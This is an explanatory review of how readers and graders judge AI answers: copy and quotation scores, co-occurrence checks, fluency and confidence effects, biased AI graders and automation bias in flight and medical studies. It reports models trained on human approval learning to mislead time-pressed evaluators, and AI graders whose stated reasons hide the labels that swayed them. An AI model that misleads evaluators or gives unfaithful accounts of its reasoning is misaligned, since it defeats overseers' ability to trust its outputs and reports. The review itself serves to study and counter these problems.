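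Suppose the document consists of the sentence "The trial found that the drug reduced deaths in patients over sixty". Four possible answers would score as follows:

| Answer | Copied fragments, in words | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug reduced deaths in patients over sixty | 8 | 1.00 | 8.0 |
| The drug increased deaths in patients over sixty | 2, 5 | 0.88 | 3.6 |
| The drug found that patients reduced the trial | 2, 2, 1, 1, 2 | 1.00 | 1.8 |
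| Fewer people above the age of 60 died if they took the medicine | 1, 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

It helps to check density as well, because the third answer has full coverage even though it is nonsense. As with similarity scores, the reversed finding scores far higher than the correct paraphrase, so neither measure is safe for judging a single sentence.

Long and colleagues compared six models' answers to 839 questions in RAGTruth, a collection in which people have marked the words that the supplied documents don't support. Models that copied more, by both measures, had fewer unsupported words. The models differ in many ways, so this doesn't show that copying caused the difference. Careful training, for example, might separately make a model copy more and make fewer errors. The comparison also doesn't show that a single model's answers are more faithful when they copy more.

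Long and colleagues then varied how much the same model copied. In one method, the model writes an answer, is prompted to review how much the answer copies and whether it addresses the question, and then revises it. With DeepSeek-V3, this method had an average faithfulness score of 89, compared with 72 when the model was just told to stick to the document. But these scores came from programs that test whether a source supports a sentence, and such programs may be more likely to approve copied sentences. The human judgements in Iyer and Caragea's study don't have this problem.

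Too much copying can also make an answer useless, even if it is faithful, because a reader who gets back most of the document still has to find the answer. Long and colleagues compared their own trained model with an earlier method for legal text. The earlier method had a median coverage of 0.99, so nearly every word came from the document, but on one test its output contained the expected answer only 18% of the time. Their model had a coverage of 0.84, and its output contained the expected answer 37% of the time.

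### Quoting from a trusted corpus

Copy coverage needs a document to compare with, and chatbots often answer without one. An alternative is to compare the answer with a large collection of text that people trust, such as Wikipedia. The QUIP score (Quoted Information Precision) does this:

QUIP = number of the text's 25-character sequences found in the corpus / number of its 25-character sequences

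Twenty-five characters is about five words. The calculation is much like the one for a plagiarism score, except that here a high result is good.

Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, used the score to train models to quote. A model wrote several answers to each question, and a program ranked them by QUIP score, so no human had to judge them. Training then made the model more likely to write answers like the higher-ranked ones. For Llama 2 7B, the average score rose from 35% to 55% on questions, and from 26% to 59% in a separate experiment where the base version continued passages from Wikipedia.

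One question was who had won the most MVP (most valuable player) awards in the NBA. Before training, the model's answer was LeBron James, although the same sentence listed more awards for Bill Russell. That answer had a QUIP score of 4%. After training, the model's answer was Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, who "has won the award a record six times", which was correct and scored 61%.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the result held beyond this one example by running TruthfulQA, a test built around falsehoods that people commonly repeat. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 47% to 52%. That is a modest gain for a 2023 model, but the training had rewarded only quotation. The share that were informative, whether or not they were truthful, fell slightly from 92% to 90%, which Zhang and colleagues think happened because the trained model declined to answer more often.

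Text with an important error can still get a high QUIP score. A 200-character sentence copied from Wikipedia contains 176 overlapping sequences of 25 characters and scores 100%. Changing one digit near the middle stops 25 of those sequences from matching, which lowers the score only to 86%. The score also treats many short quotations like a few long ones, although matching common five-word phrases proves little.

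### Counting how often a subject and object appear together

Another possible check is to count how often an answer's wording appears in a model's training text, on the theory that models are more accurate on common topics. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (Zhang, Gotti and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models whose training text is public, searching 1.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). On general-knowledge questions, the frequency of the question's wording predicted correct answers with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Counting the answer's wording was not reliable either, because very common answers were often wrong. The probability the model gave its answer was a better predictor than any of these counts.

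A subtler method counts how often the two things a sentence connects appear near each other. In *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a small language model picks out the sentence's subject and object, and a program reduces them to their main words. The program then counts the places in Wikipedia where all those words occur within a set distance of each other. The wording between them doesn't have to match, so a correct paraphrase can get the same count as a copy.

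For example, a model wrote that the ZIP code of Ronkonkoma, New York, is 11777, but it is 11779. "Ronkonkoma" and "11777" never occurred together in the Wikipedia index, so the count was zero. GPT-4o-mini, which Fan and colleagues used for comparison, had accepted the claim.

Fan and colleagues tested how well the counts track accuracy by checking 700 sentences from Llama 3.1 8B's answers by hand, using web searches. The share of correct sentences rose at each step across the five groups, from 24% for a count of zero to 81% for counts of 20 or more. Unlike most of the summary research, which was about faithfulness, this result is about accuracy.

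Suppose a batch contains 100 sentences with a count of zero and 100 with a count of at least 20. At the audit's error rates, 95 of the 200 would be wrong. Flagging every sentence with a count of zero would catch 76 of those and wrongly flag 24 of the 105 correct sentences, for an AUROC of about 0.79. This batch is unusually easy because it leaves out the counts in between. Fan and colleagues chose their sentences by count, so we can't tell from the audit how counts would be distributed in a typical batch or how well the check would work on one.

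They built the method for training rather than for readers. During training, a sentence lost points if its count was zero and gained points if its count was 20 or more. The model was also rewarded for a correct final answer and the right format. Llama 3.2 3B's average score on five sets of factual questions rose from 30% to 38% with the rewards from the counts, and to 33% without them. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the counts evidently carry some information about which statements are true.

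### Errors that survive a good match

Copying a false source produces a false answer. Long and colleagues trained small models to prefer copied answers, then tested them on questions whose supplied documents contradict known facts. The test counts an answer as right if it follows the document. Llama 3 8B's score rose from about two-thirds to 93%, so training it to be faithful to the document made it repeat more falsehoods. Long and colleagues warn that their method can reproduce incorrect sources word for word.

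Co-occurrence counts can be misleading for popular myths. An article debunking the idea that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon puts "Great Wall" and "Moon" close together, just as an article repeating the myth would. The counts also don't reflect how the subject and object are related, so "the drug reduced deaths" and "the drug increased deaths" get the same number. Fan and colleagues tried adding the words for the relation to the search when a pair was common, but the trained model then got 61% of one set of trivia questions right, compared with 66% without the addition.

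Conversely, true but rare facts can get the same count as invented ones. For someone who isn't in Wikipedia, both the correct birthday and a made-up one get a count of zero. In the audit, about one in four zero-count sentences was true, so deleting them all would remove a good deal of correct information, probably about the least-known people and places.

Fragments of a true text can also combine into a false one. Durmus and colleagues cite an article about the death of the world's oldest person, who was "Born on March 5, 1898". A summarization system wrote, "The world's oldest person has died on March 5, 1898." Every word lies inside a copied fragment, so the coverage is 1.00. The density is 5.2, higher than for the reversed drug finding in the table above.

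Even an unbroken quotation can mislead if it leaves out the words around it. Durmus and colleagues illustrate copying part of a sentence with "the plane was coming back from the NCAA final", from a sentence that continues "according to spokesman John Twork". Without that attribution, a spokesman's statement reads as fact. They left such extracts out of their human evaluation because they expected them to be faithful, so their figures don't measure how often this happens. A reader can catch many of these cases by finding the quotation in the source and reading the sentences around it.

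## How fluent and confident writing affects judgement

Readers who have no source to check an answer against often judge it by how easy it is to read and how confident it sounds. Long before chatbots existed, psychologists found that people tend to believe easy text and confident speakers. This can serve people well when ease and confidence go with knowledge, but with language models they may not, because a model can write just as well about things it never learned.

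### Why text that is easy to read seems truer

Processing fluency is how easy a piece of information feels to take in. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, varied only the colour of text to test whether fluency affects belief. They showed 229 students 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Blue and red statements stood out, while green, yellow and light blue ones were harder to read. The students judged the harder ones true about half the time, as they would by guessing, and the clearer ones significantly more often.

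The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. Repeating a statement has a larger effect, which Dechêne and colleagues (2010) put at 0.49 standard deviations after combining 70 studies. Intelligence seems to offer little protection, since De keersmaecker (2019) found the repetition effect across levels of cognitive ability and styles of thinking. Fluency also affects judgements of trust, risk and beauty, according to a review by Schwarz (2020).

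Wording can have the same effect as colour. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes an experiment in which people found "Birds of a feather flock together" truer than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly". In another, participants received statements from a male and a female source and learned that everything from one source was false. Later they still judged those false statements true more often than new statements. They had apparently forgotten the source, but the statements felt familiar.

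Reber and Unkelbach argue that trusting this feeling can be reasonable. People process a statement more easily if they have met it before, so if most of what they meet is true, ease is some evidence of truth. Their argument rests on Bayes' theorem, which for this case gives

odds that an easy statement is true = odds that any statement is true × (share of true statements that read easily / share of false statements that read easily).

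Suppose 60% of true statements and 40% of false ones read easily. A statement with a 50% chance of being true then has a 60% chance once we know it reads easily. But if a language model writes so well that 98% of its statements read easily, whether true or false, then knowing that one reads easily doesn't change the chance that it is true.

Reber and Unkelbach also point out that people can't tell where a feeling of ease comes from. A new sentence built like familiar true ones may feel just as easy to read, though its structure doesn't make it true. In 2010 they knew of no experiments on this, but a wrong birthday in a well-formed sentence fits their description.

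People can learn to distrust fluency. In an experiment by Unkelbach, participants practised on statements whose truth they knew, such as "Aluminum is heavier than gold." For one group, all the easy-to-read statements were false, and these participants later judged hard-to-read statements true more often. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) found that this is harder to learn when the ease comes from repetition rather than colour. Learning it also takes clear feedback about what is false, which people reading chatbot answers rarely get.

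### Why people believe confident speakers

The confidence heuristic is the habit of treating confidence as a sign of knowledge. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people rely on it only until they learn how well a speaker's confidence matches the speaker's accuracy. Two experiments in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) support this. According to The Psychologist, participants judged two witnesses to a car accident and at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident one more credible.

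In a review reported in Neuroscience News' *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications*, Wixted and Wells conclude that an eyewitness's confidence is a useful guide to accuracy when the witness first identifies a suspect. It is no longer a useful guide by the time of a trial, because coaching and repeated identifications may have inflated it.

Participants in the accident experiments changed their minds only after they learned about the error, but chatbot users often never learn that an answer was wrong. The evaluators who missed Gemini's error about the UNESCO charter, for example, had no reason to trust its tone any less on the next question.

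### Experiments on length and hedging

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the chance that a language model's answer was right. Each participant judged 40 answers and saw the question and the model's explanation for each. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

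Of these participants, 122 read the explanations the models normally give. Their estimates separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They were also overconfident in the models' answers to the exam questions.

The other 179 saw explanations that Steyvers and colleagues had varied in confidence and length. The wording expressed that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and the answer came with a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while statements without an explanation had about 9, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." The answers were already fixed, and each question appeared about equally often in each style, so the style gave no information about whether an answer was right.

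Even so, participants were more confident with a short explanation than with none, and more confident still with a long one. Their confidence also rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure". But the longer explanations didn't help them spot wrong answers. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that was not statistically significant.

A longer explanation doesn't necessarily help people spot a wrong answer, because a model can argue for or against nearly anything. When told to sound unsure about a correct physics answer, GPT-3.5 suggested that two carts stuck together might be moving in different directions. Most participants also lacked the knowledge to judge the reasoning. On the exam questions, they went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.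 Experts might benefit more from a long explanation.

Hedging can reduce misplaced trust. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with it less and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

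Small changes in wording can make a large difference. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer depending on the words that introduced it:

| Words before the answer | Share who would rely on it |
|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I am sure it's | 84% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

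The percentages go up in steps of four, which suggests about 25 responses for each phrase. "Pretty sure" and "fairly sure" therefore differ by only about four people, but the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance.

Hedges help readers tell right answers from wrong ones only if they appear more often on the wrong ones. A model that hedged everything would lower trust in true and false statements alike, as a blanket "AI-generated" label might. Steyvers and colleagues simulated more informative hedging by keeping only the cases in which the wording matched the probability the model assigned to its answer. In those cases, participants' estimates separated right from wrong answers better for all three models.

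But their own answers to the exam questions did not improve. Readers who know that an answer is doubtful still need a source for a better one. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a guide for designers, suggests first-person hedges but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, and advises testing them with a system's users.

There is less evidence on how people handle polished answers over a longer session. Oliveira and colleagues report that their evaluators relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser, and accepted well-formed wrong answers. The researchers changed the tasks and the evaluation forms between rounds, so the unfamiliar forms or fatigue could also explain the result.

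### How much style reveals about accuracy

People would be right to use these cues if better-looking answers were more often correct. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested one such cue, how relevant an answer looks. They put 737 questions that needed a written answer to 15 language models without web access. Two language models, one of which was also among the 15, then scored each answer for relevance (how directly it addressed the question) and correctness (how well it agreed with a reference answer that legal experts had approved).

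On a scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.73 to 0.82 for relevance but only 0.31 to 0.45 for correctness. Across all 11,055 answers, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. If a reader picked the more relevant of two random answers, it would be the more correct one about 53% of the time.

Allowing for noise in the correctness scores, which could hide a stronger relationship, raises the correlation only from 0.08 to about 0.11. This noise estimate comes from a second automatic grader, whose scores on a subset of the answers had a correlation of only 0.56 with the main ones.

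Across the 15 models, average relevance and average correctness had a correlation of −0.46, so models with more relevant answers tended to be less correct. Qwen2.5 72B had the most relevant answers but came 12th for correctness. With so few models, the correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and GPT-5.4, which came first for correctness, was also above average for relevance.

Manrique and colleagues conclude that fluency does not imply correctness, but relevance is not the same as fluency, since a clumsy answer can still address a question directly. Their closest measure of style was a set of readability formulas based mainly on word and sentence length. Models that wrote denser prose seemed to be more correct, but no clear relationship remained after the researchers accounted for answer length.

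Longer answers tended to be more correct, with a correlation of 0.21 across answers and 0.78 across models. The models' average answers ranged from 72 words for Qwen2.5 72B to 150 for Claude Opus 4.5. Stronger models write more, and a long answer has more room for points that earn credit. Some of the correlation across answers probably comes from the questions, because those that called for a long analysis scored higher than those that asked for one exact fact, such as which judge wrote a ruling.

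This is consistent with the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, which lengthened the explanation but kept the answer the same. A long answer may be a sign of a stronger model, but asking a model for a longer explanation of an answer it has already chosen doesn't make that answer more likely to be right.

Organization is another cue that readers can take in at a glance. Jones, Olsen and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Six Large Language Models' Generative Ability*, had six AI systems write about four specialist topics in eye medicine in 2025, using free accounts. Two eye specialists scored the texts from 0 to 3:

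| Quality | Lowest average | Highest average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organization | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Medical accuracy | 1.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Literature support | 0.75 | 3.0 | 2.25 |

Four systems tied for the best organization, including ChatGPT and OpenEvidence, a medical system. OpenEvidence got full marks for literature support, which covers whether the references are real and back up the text, while ChatGPT shared the lowest mark. A reader who went by organization could not have chosen between them.

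Poor presentation was more informative. Microsoft's Copilot came last for both organization and accuracy. Asked about corneal transplants, it returned only a link to a video about knee-ligament surgery, an error that readers can spot without medical training. Each system answered only four prompts, and its scores varied a lot between them, so a half-point difference in organization is weak evidence.

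Clumsy writing can therefore be a useful warning of errors, even if smooth writing is only weak evidence of accuracy. Take the earlier batch of 1,000 answers with 100 wrong ones, and suppose that 30% of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones are clumsily written. Of the 48 clumsy answers, 30 (63%) are wrong. Among the other 952, 7.4% are wrong, not much below the base rate of 10%. If a better model writes smoothly whether or not it is right, readers lose this warning.

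Experts who have the source can also give higher marks to a less faithful text. In *Quality, readability, and information fidelity*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected doctors' explanations of drug treatments from 70 patient consent forms and had DeepSeek-V4-pro write a version for each patient. Three rheumatologists, who had the patients' records but did not know who wrote which text, gave the AI versions a median score of 60 and the doctors' versions 50.

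Other doctors checked every statement against the records. They found hallucinations in 19 of the 70 AI texts (27%) and in none of the doctors' texts. Most of the hallucinations were medically plausible guesses that the model stated as facts about the patient. Yet the rheumatologists' scores for fidelity to the records did not differ significantly between the AI texts and the doctors' texts.

Writing style doesn't explain the AI texts' higher total, because scores for it were also about equal. Nearly all of the ten-point difference came from fuller coverage of benefits, risks and alternatives, which is a real merit in a consent form. Fewer of the AI texts had omissions (6, against 14 of the others), though this difference could be due to chance. The rheumatologists may have had good reasons for the high scores, but someone who saw only the scores would not have guessed that more than a quarter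 of the AI texts contained invented details.

### How training on approval can make wrong answers more convincing

The reward models that developers use in training usually learn from people's ratings of answers. Raters who check every claim reward accuracy, but those without the time or knowledge to check also reward whatever makes an answer look right.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and raters approve 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The overall approval rate is 65%. Training then makes the wrong answers more convincing without changing the model's accuracy, and raters now approve 60% of the wrong answers. Overall approval rises to 75%, so the model appears to have improved. But the AUROC of the raters' judgement falls from 0.75 to 0.65, which means their approval has become a worse guide to which answers are right.

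Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) observed something like this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a study of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The models answered questions about long passages and completed programming tasks, and human evaluators had only a few minutes to judge each answer. After training, the models convinced the evaluators more often without being right more often, and the evaluators accepted more of the wrong answers. With more time or better checking tools, the evaluators would presumably have done better.

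Training models on human approval can also discourage hedging. *Relying on the Unreliable* examined human preference data used in this training and found that people tended to mark down answers that expressed uncertainty. A model trained on such preferences learns to leave out phrases like "I'm not sure", which would have made most people stop relying on the answer. This can make the model sound more confident without making it more accurate.

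### AI graders and irrelevant labels

Researchers and developers now often use language models to grade answers because human graders are slow and expensive. But earlier studies found that these models tend to rate longer answers higher regardless of quality, and that they favour their own output.

They also react to labels that have nothing to do with the text. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the better of two texts and give a reason, using 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories. Each text carried an invented label, such as a date of 2025 or 1950. The researchers then swapped the two labels and asked again.

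A grader that judged only the texts would choose the same ones both times. But GPT-4o chose the first of two factual answers 72 times out of 100 when the label made it the new one, and 42 times when the label made it the old one. That is a shift of 30 percentage points. The table gives the shifts towards the label named first:

| Labels | Grader | Factual answers | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or old | GPT-4o | 30 | 16 |
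| New or old | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 | 4 |
| Human or language model | GPT-4o | 4 | 16 |
| Human or language model | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 22 |
| Expert or unknown source | GPT-4o | 18 | – |

With 100 pairs, a shift of 4 to 6 points is only a handful of verdicts and may mean nothing. Using the labels is also partly reasonable, since facts from 1950 may be out of date and an expert is more likely than an unknown source to be right. The justifications are harder to defend, because they cited reasons such as clarity and completeness and never mentioned a label. A person who read them to check on the grader would not have known that the label mattered.

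Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six graders and more kinds of label. The largest shift was 74 points, when Qwen3 235B compared stories labelled as written by "educated" and "uneducated" authors. Only 13% of its justifications mentioned education. Gender and ethnicity labels had no consistent effect on any of the six graders.

The reasons a grader gave were a poor guide to what had influenced its verdicts. Qwen3 mentioned the date in 57% of its justifications for factual answers, yet the date still shifted its verdicts by 32 points. It mentioned ethnicity in 46% of them, although that label barely changed its verdicts. All six graders are old by now, and labels may affect newer ones less.

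Another known weakness of AI graders is favouring their own answers, but a newer model, GPT-5.4, showed no sign of this in the study of Colombian law. It graded a sample of answers that included its own, and legal experts graded many of the same answers without knowing which model had written them. GPT-5.4 tended to be stricter than the experts, by about 0.5 points out of 5 on average for other models' answers and 0.7 for its own. It also ranked the 15 models much as the experts did, with a correlation of 0.88. It was less reliable at judging individual answers, and missed about four in five of those the experts considered useful to a practising lawyer.

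## Automation bias and why people stop checking

The experiments on tone and length required participants to judge every answer. In everyday use, readers don't have to, and many accept an answer without looking further. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, such as copying a false date from a chatbot into a report. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine gave no warning. The DARU article may be a case of omission, since two of its authors had ChatGPT check the references for mistakes and false ones still went to print.

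### Experiments with a flight simulator

Much early research on automation bias took place in aviation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students fly a simple simulator, half of them with a computer aid. Skitka describes the task in *Automation*, a report to NASA. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the plane passed a marker on the map.

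There were 100 such events. The aid announced 94 of them and recommended a button for each, but six of those recommendations were wrong. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

Students without the aid missed 3% of the six unannounced events, while students with it missed 41%. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions.

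The aid was still worth having in this task. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 83 of the other 88 events, compared with 72 for students without it. Over all 100 events, the averages were 89 and 84. Someone who looked only at these totals would have kept the aid but missed the new errors.

The students in Skitka's experiment expected the aid to make some mistakes. On average they guessed that 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do. People may rely on a system they only half trust because it saves time or effort. The students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments made more errors of both kinds.

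Professional pilots made similar errors. In simulated flights, nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, though they later said that this warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire (Aviation Today, 2000). Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) found that pilots also tended to falsely remember seeing the expected signs of a problem. This makes automation bias hard to study by asking people whether they checked.

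### Why rare errors are easy to miss

Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), attribute both kinds of error to how people divide their attention. Someone with several things to do gives less attention to a task that a machine seems to be handling well. If nothing goes wrong, trust grows and attention can drop further. A heavy workload makes this worse, because the other tasks leave less attention for checking.

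Suppose someone checks 50 answers from a system that is right 98% of the time. The expected number of errors is 50 × 0.02 = 1, and the chance of finding none is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. At two minutes per answer, they would work for an hour and forty minutes to find one error on average. If the system were right only 80% of the time, the same work would turn up an average of ten.

A run of correct answers at the start is also weak evidence that checking is unnecessary. A system that is right 98% of the time has an 82% chance of getting its first ten answers right, but one that is right 90% of the time still has a 35% chance. A reader who then stops checking the less accurate system will accept about five errors in the next 50 answers.

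Inattention can cancel out the benefit of a more accurate system. Suppose one system is right 90% of the time, and readers catch 90% of its errors because the errors turn up often enough to keep them alert. One answer in 100 is then wrong and unnoticed. If a better system is right 98% of the time but readers catch only 30% of its errors, 1.4 answers in 100 are wrong and unnoticed.

Checking less as a system improves is reasonable up to a point. If each check takes two minutes and one in 50 finds an error, checking is worthwhile only when missing an error would be worse than losing 100 minutes of work. That is clearly true of a wrong dose in a prescription, but probably not of a wrong date in a private note. People may stop checking in both cases, though, if their attention depends on how often they find errors rather than on how much harm the errors do.

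Readers also need to find out about errors to learn from them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a language model, which the researchers had told which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right for some participants and always wrong for others.

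When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful assistants persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful ones 21%. Without this feedback, the helpful assistants persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful ones 48%, so participants had not learned which assistants to distrust. They tended to rely heavily on the assistants at first, and relied on them less only when they saw evidence of errors. In another experiment, participants relied more on language models than on human advisers (83% to 65%).

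*The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study in which people researched products with a search tool based on a language model. They tended to accept the first answer, even on hard tasks where the tool was often wrong. In another study the paper cites, people who answered medical questions with access to AI checked facts significantly less and did worse.

### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

Medical imaging is a good test of whether expertise protects people, because radiologists can see the evidence for themselves. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists assign 50 mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion for cancer. With each mammogram came a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review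 *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the shares of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists rated the mammogram correctly more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got most of these mammograms wrong. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the study did not compare these results with reading without AI, so it can't show how many of them the radiologists would have rated correctly on their own.

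A smaller study in *Radiology* does include that comparison. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026), ten readers interpreted 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The tool failed to mark 14 of the cancers. The readers detected a median of 71% of these cancers without AI and 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less closely with AI, making 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47 without it.

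This is the same kind of omission error that the students made when the flight aid gave no prompt. Commission errors, though, did not increase. When the tool wrongly marked 14 healthy cases, readers correctly cleared them 39% of the time, up from 21%. Each mark came with a score out of 100, so one possible reason is that low scores reassured readers about areas that had worried them.

Readers always did the reading with AI second, so practice may explain some of their improvement on healthy cases, but it can hardly explain why they found fewer cancers. The tool was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases because the researchers chose a difficult set. The study therefore shows what can happen when such a tool makes an error, but not how often it makes one in a clinic.

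### People answering with language models

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* reports the largest experiment with language models. Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people versions of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which had hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. They consulted it on more than half of the questions.

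Participants with the assistant scored 25 percentage points higher than people without it when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after errors. By these figures, access to the assistant raises average accuracy whenever it is right more than 37.5% of the time, because 25 × 0.375 = 15 × 0.625. Average accuracy can therefore rise even when people make many errors they would have avoided on their own.

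Time pressure lowered scores overall, but this pattern remained. A correct assistant offset some of the drop, and a wrong one still reduced accuracy. People deferred to AI more if they trusted it more, scored lower on fluid intelligence, or enjoyed hard thinking less.

Physicians trained in AI were also vulnerable. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

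The physicians given flawed recommendations scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 points. That difference is an average over six cases, only three of which had flawed advice. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the difference on the flawed cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it shows that wrong advice lowered scores compared with correct advice, but not whether these physicians would have done better with no AI advice.

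The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely than at baseline and wrong advice made them less likely. It also finds that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. Quick checks may therefore reduce automation bias partly because people are more willing to do them.

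### When experts ignore good advice

People can also err by rejecting a machine's correct output, which researchers call underreliance. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either a language model plus conventional resources or conventional resources alone. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model by itself scored 16 points higher than the physicians who used conventional resources.

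The physicians with the model therefore missed most of the improvement available to them. Some may have asked it poor questions, and others may have seen the right diagnosis and dismissed it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* summarizes later trials, which suggest that physicians gain more when they are also trained in AI. The Pakistani trial suggests that such training doesn't protect them from wrong advice.

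Deference may also be less common in real clinics than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by physicians with and without a chatbot's help, and a classifier could barely tell them apart. The physicians evidently hadn't copied the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But the trial included no planted errors, so it can't show how they would have responded to wrong advice.

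A remedy that makes people suspicious of everything would reduce overreliance, the acceptance of wrong outputs, but increase underreliance. To tell whether people have become better at using a system, researchers need two rates, which Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, report:

adoption of correct advice = wrong first answers changed to the AI's correct one / all cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

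resistance to wrong advice = correct first answers kept / all cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

Someone who always follows the AI accepts 100% of its correct advice and rejects 0% of its wrong advice, and someone who never follows it gets the reverse. A person who follows it at random, say 70% of the time, accepts 70% of the correct advice and rejects 30% of the wrong advice. The two rates add up to 100% in each case, so only a sum above 100% shows that people are telling good advice from bad.

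Chanda and colleagues had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians then saw answers from a system called CORA, with passages from its sources, and could revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. They adopted correct advice in 110 of 171 cases (64%) and resisted wrong advice in 31 of 48 (65%). These two rates add up to 129%, which is better than the 100% expected by chance but far from the ideal of 200%.

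The physicians left 61 correct suggestions unused and gave up 17 correct answers because of wrong advice. Underreliance therefore hurt their accuracy more than overreliance did, but CORA was wrong on only about one question in seven. With a less accurate system, overreliance could easily do more harm. In medicine, the two errors may also differ in seriousness, because a physician who drops a correct diagnosis makes an error that would not have occurred without the advice.

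### Warnings, training and accountability

Skitka tested several simple remedies in a second flight experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. One group learned that they could check the aid against the instruments, and they followed 64% of the wrong instructions. Another group learned that they had to check, and they followed 55%. A third group also learned about commission and omission errors and how to prevent them, and they followed 43%.

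A short lesson explaining the bias prevented about a third of the commission errors. It didn't significantly reduce omission errors, and students still missed 31% of the unannounced events on average. Checking an instruction takes only a glance at the right gauge, while noticing an unannounced problem takes continuous attention.

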